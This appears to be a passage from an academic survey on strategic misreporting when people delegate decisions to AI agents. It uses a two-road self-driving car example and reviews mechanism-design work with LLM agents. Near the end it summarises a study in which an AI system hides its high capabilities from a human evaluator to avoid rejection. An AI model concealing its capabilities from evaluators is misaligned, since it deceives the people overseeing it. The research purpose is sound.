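An example with two roads shows how much each answer matters. Olga and Paul drive to work at the same time in self-driving cars. The motorway takes 20 minutes for one car, or 40 minutes each if both use it. The coast road always takes 30. Each passenger tells their car how many extra minutes of motorway driving they would accept to avoid the coast road. Olga's true figure is 0 and Paul's is 5, so the coast road is as bad for Paul as 35 minutes on the motorway.

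By custom, Paul's car takes the motorway and Olga's takes the coast road. This is an equilibrium, because either would lose by switching. Both cars can see both reports before they choose.

If Olga reports 15 instead of 0, her car treats the coast road as equivalent to a 45-minute journey. It will now take the motorway even if it has to share it. Paul's car can see this, so it takes the coast road, and Paul ends up with the equivalent of a 35-minute journey instead of a 20-minute one. Lying cuts Olga's journey from 30 minutes to 20, even though her car is loyal and nobody has threatened her.

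The middle column fills in the list for this example. Each change in the last column, made by itself, removes her reason to lie.

| Question | Answer in the example | Change that makes honesty best |
|---|---|---|
| Private preferences | Olga's figure is 0, Paul's is 5 | Paul's is 12, so his car won't give way |
| Learning | Cars take reports at face value | Cars rely on people's past journeys |
| Who sees reports | Both cars see both reports | Each car sees only its own passenger's |
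| Commitment | Only through a passenger's report | Paul's car commits to the motorway first |
| Combining preferences | Each car serves its own passenger | A controller minimises the reported total and charges for harm |
| Cost of a lie | None | The same report governs many other trips |
| Changing preferences | Tastes are fixed | Olga would come to love the coast road |
| Expected equilibrium | Paul's car gets the motorway | Olga's car gets it |

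If Paul's car can't see Olga's report and the cars choose only once, Paul's car stays on the motorway whatever she says. The exaggeration that saved her 10 minutes before now only sends her own car into the traffic, so her journey takes 40 minutes instead of 30.

Paul's preferences can have the same effect. If his figure were 12, the coast road would count as 42 minutes for him, so his car would choose to share the motorway. Olga doesn't know his figure. If she exaggerates, she saves 10 minutes when his figure is below 10 and loses 10 when it is above, so she should exaggerate only if she thinks it is more likely to be below 10.

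A traffic controller that simply minimised the reported total would not remove the incentive to deceive. If both people are honest, the total is 50 minutes when Paul takes the motorway and 55 when Olga does. If Olga reports 6, the first total rises to 56 and the controller gives her the motorway. Her misreport works even if Paul's car never sees it. Charging her for the 15 minutes Paul loses would stop her, because she gains only 10.

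The natural cost of lying matters if Olga can't give her car a separate report for each day. Suppose roadworks on some other days slow the motorway to 40 minutes even for one car. If she had lied, her car would still avoid the coast road on those days and waste 10 minutes. If roadworks were more common than mornings with Paul, she would do better to tell the truth.

The change in her tastes is harder to judge. Suppose a few months on the coast road would make her enjoy it so much that it felt like 15 minutes. She would then be better off than on the motorway, so honesty would benefit her in the long run. But by her present tastes, she would still lose 10 minutes every morning. Whoever writes the model has to decide whether to use her present or her future tastes.

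### What existing models leave out

No existing model seems to cover all eight questions. The vaccine game specifies private preferences, visible statements and who can make threats, but Mia and Tom can't change each other's tastes, and the humans speak honestly unless someone coerces them. Delegation games leave out reports and learning. Since the work on robots that learn from several people's demonstrations, researchers seem to have given little attention to what a person loses by lying.

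Recent work fills some of the gaps. Dube allows an assistant to turn reports into actions by any fixed rule, and shows how much the rule matters. An advertiser whose agent bids the value she reports is in the same position as Dan and Eva when they bid for themselves, so she should be honest in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. When Dan and Eva used learning agents, they had reason to be honest in the first-price auction but not in the second-price one. So a regulator who knew only the auction rules could not tell whether advertisers had a reason to lie.

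Dube also shows that a bad assistant doesn't necessarily give people a reason to lie. An assistant that ignores its user's reports is useless, but its user gains nothing by misreporting. Sampling an assistant's behaviour gives an estimate of how much its user could gain by misreporting, though this method treats everyone else's assistants as fixed.

A third party could also try to discover the assistants' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows how an outsider can learn the payoffs of regret-minimising agents by paying them and watching how they respond. The outsider would learn only how much better one action is than another for the agent. If a firm had given its agent a false cost, the payoffs the outsider learned would reflect that false cost.

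*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people delegated decisions to autonomous agents. Delegation seemed to work as a commitment because it prevented people from changing course mid-game. This supports the idea that a person can commit herself through what she tells an agent, but it doesn't show that people lie to do so.

Two newer works study how rules for combining preferences affect honesty. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents ranked possible partners, and a matching rule paired them. Under the Boston rule, which gives priority to first choices, agents that misreported their rankings got partners they preferred. Under another rule, EADA, few of the agents that misreported did, although neither rule is strategyproof. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly select what a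 model learns from, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting, whatever the other reports.

Changing preferences remain difficult to handle even with one human and one assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee for assistance games doesn't cover preferences that respond to what happens in the game, and they proved fundamental limits on learning to assist someone with such preferences.

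Most of these models assume the players agree about which game they are playing. Benavoli and colleagues treat the parameters of their game as common knowledge, and standard multi-agent influence models make a similar assumption. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop this assumption. In their example, a human who can already see an AI system's capabilities tests whether the system reports them honestly. The system thinks she can't see them and will reject it if they are high. It therefore hides its high capabilities, and she rejects it for being dishonest. This outcome isn't an equilibrium of either the real game or the one the system thinks it is playing.

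They show that a Nash equilibrium still exists when beliefs differ in this way, but consider it a poor prediction because it can require a player to expect others to act irrationally. They suggest starting instead with the simplest player in someone's mental model. The analyst finds that player's best choice, then the best response to it, and continues until every real player has a strategy.

Olga could make the same kind of mistake as the AI system. Suppose each car receives only its own passenger's report, but Olga thinks Paul's car also receives her report. She expects it to give way, so she reports 15. Paul's car doesn't have her report and follows the custom, so she and Paul both spend 40 minutes on the motorway. If she had known that only her own car received her report, she would have told the truth and arrived 10 minutes earlier.
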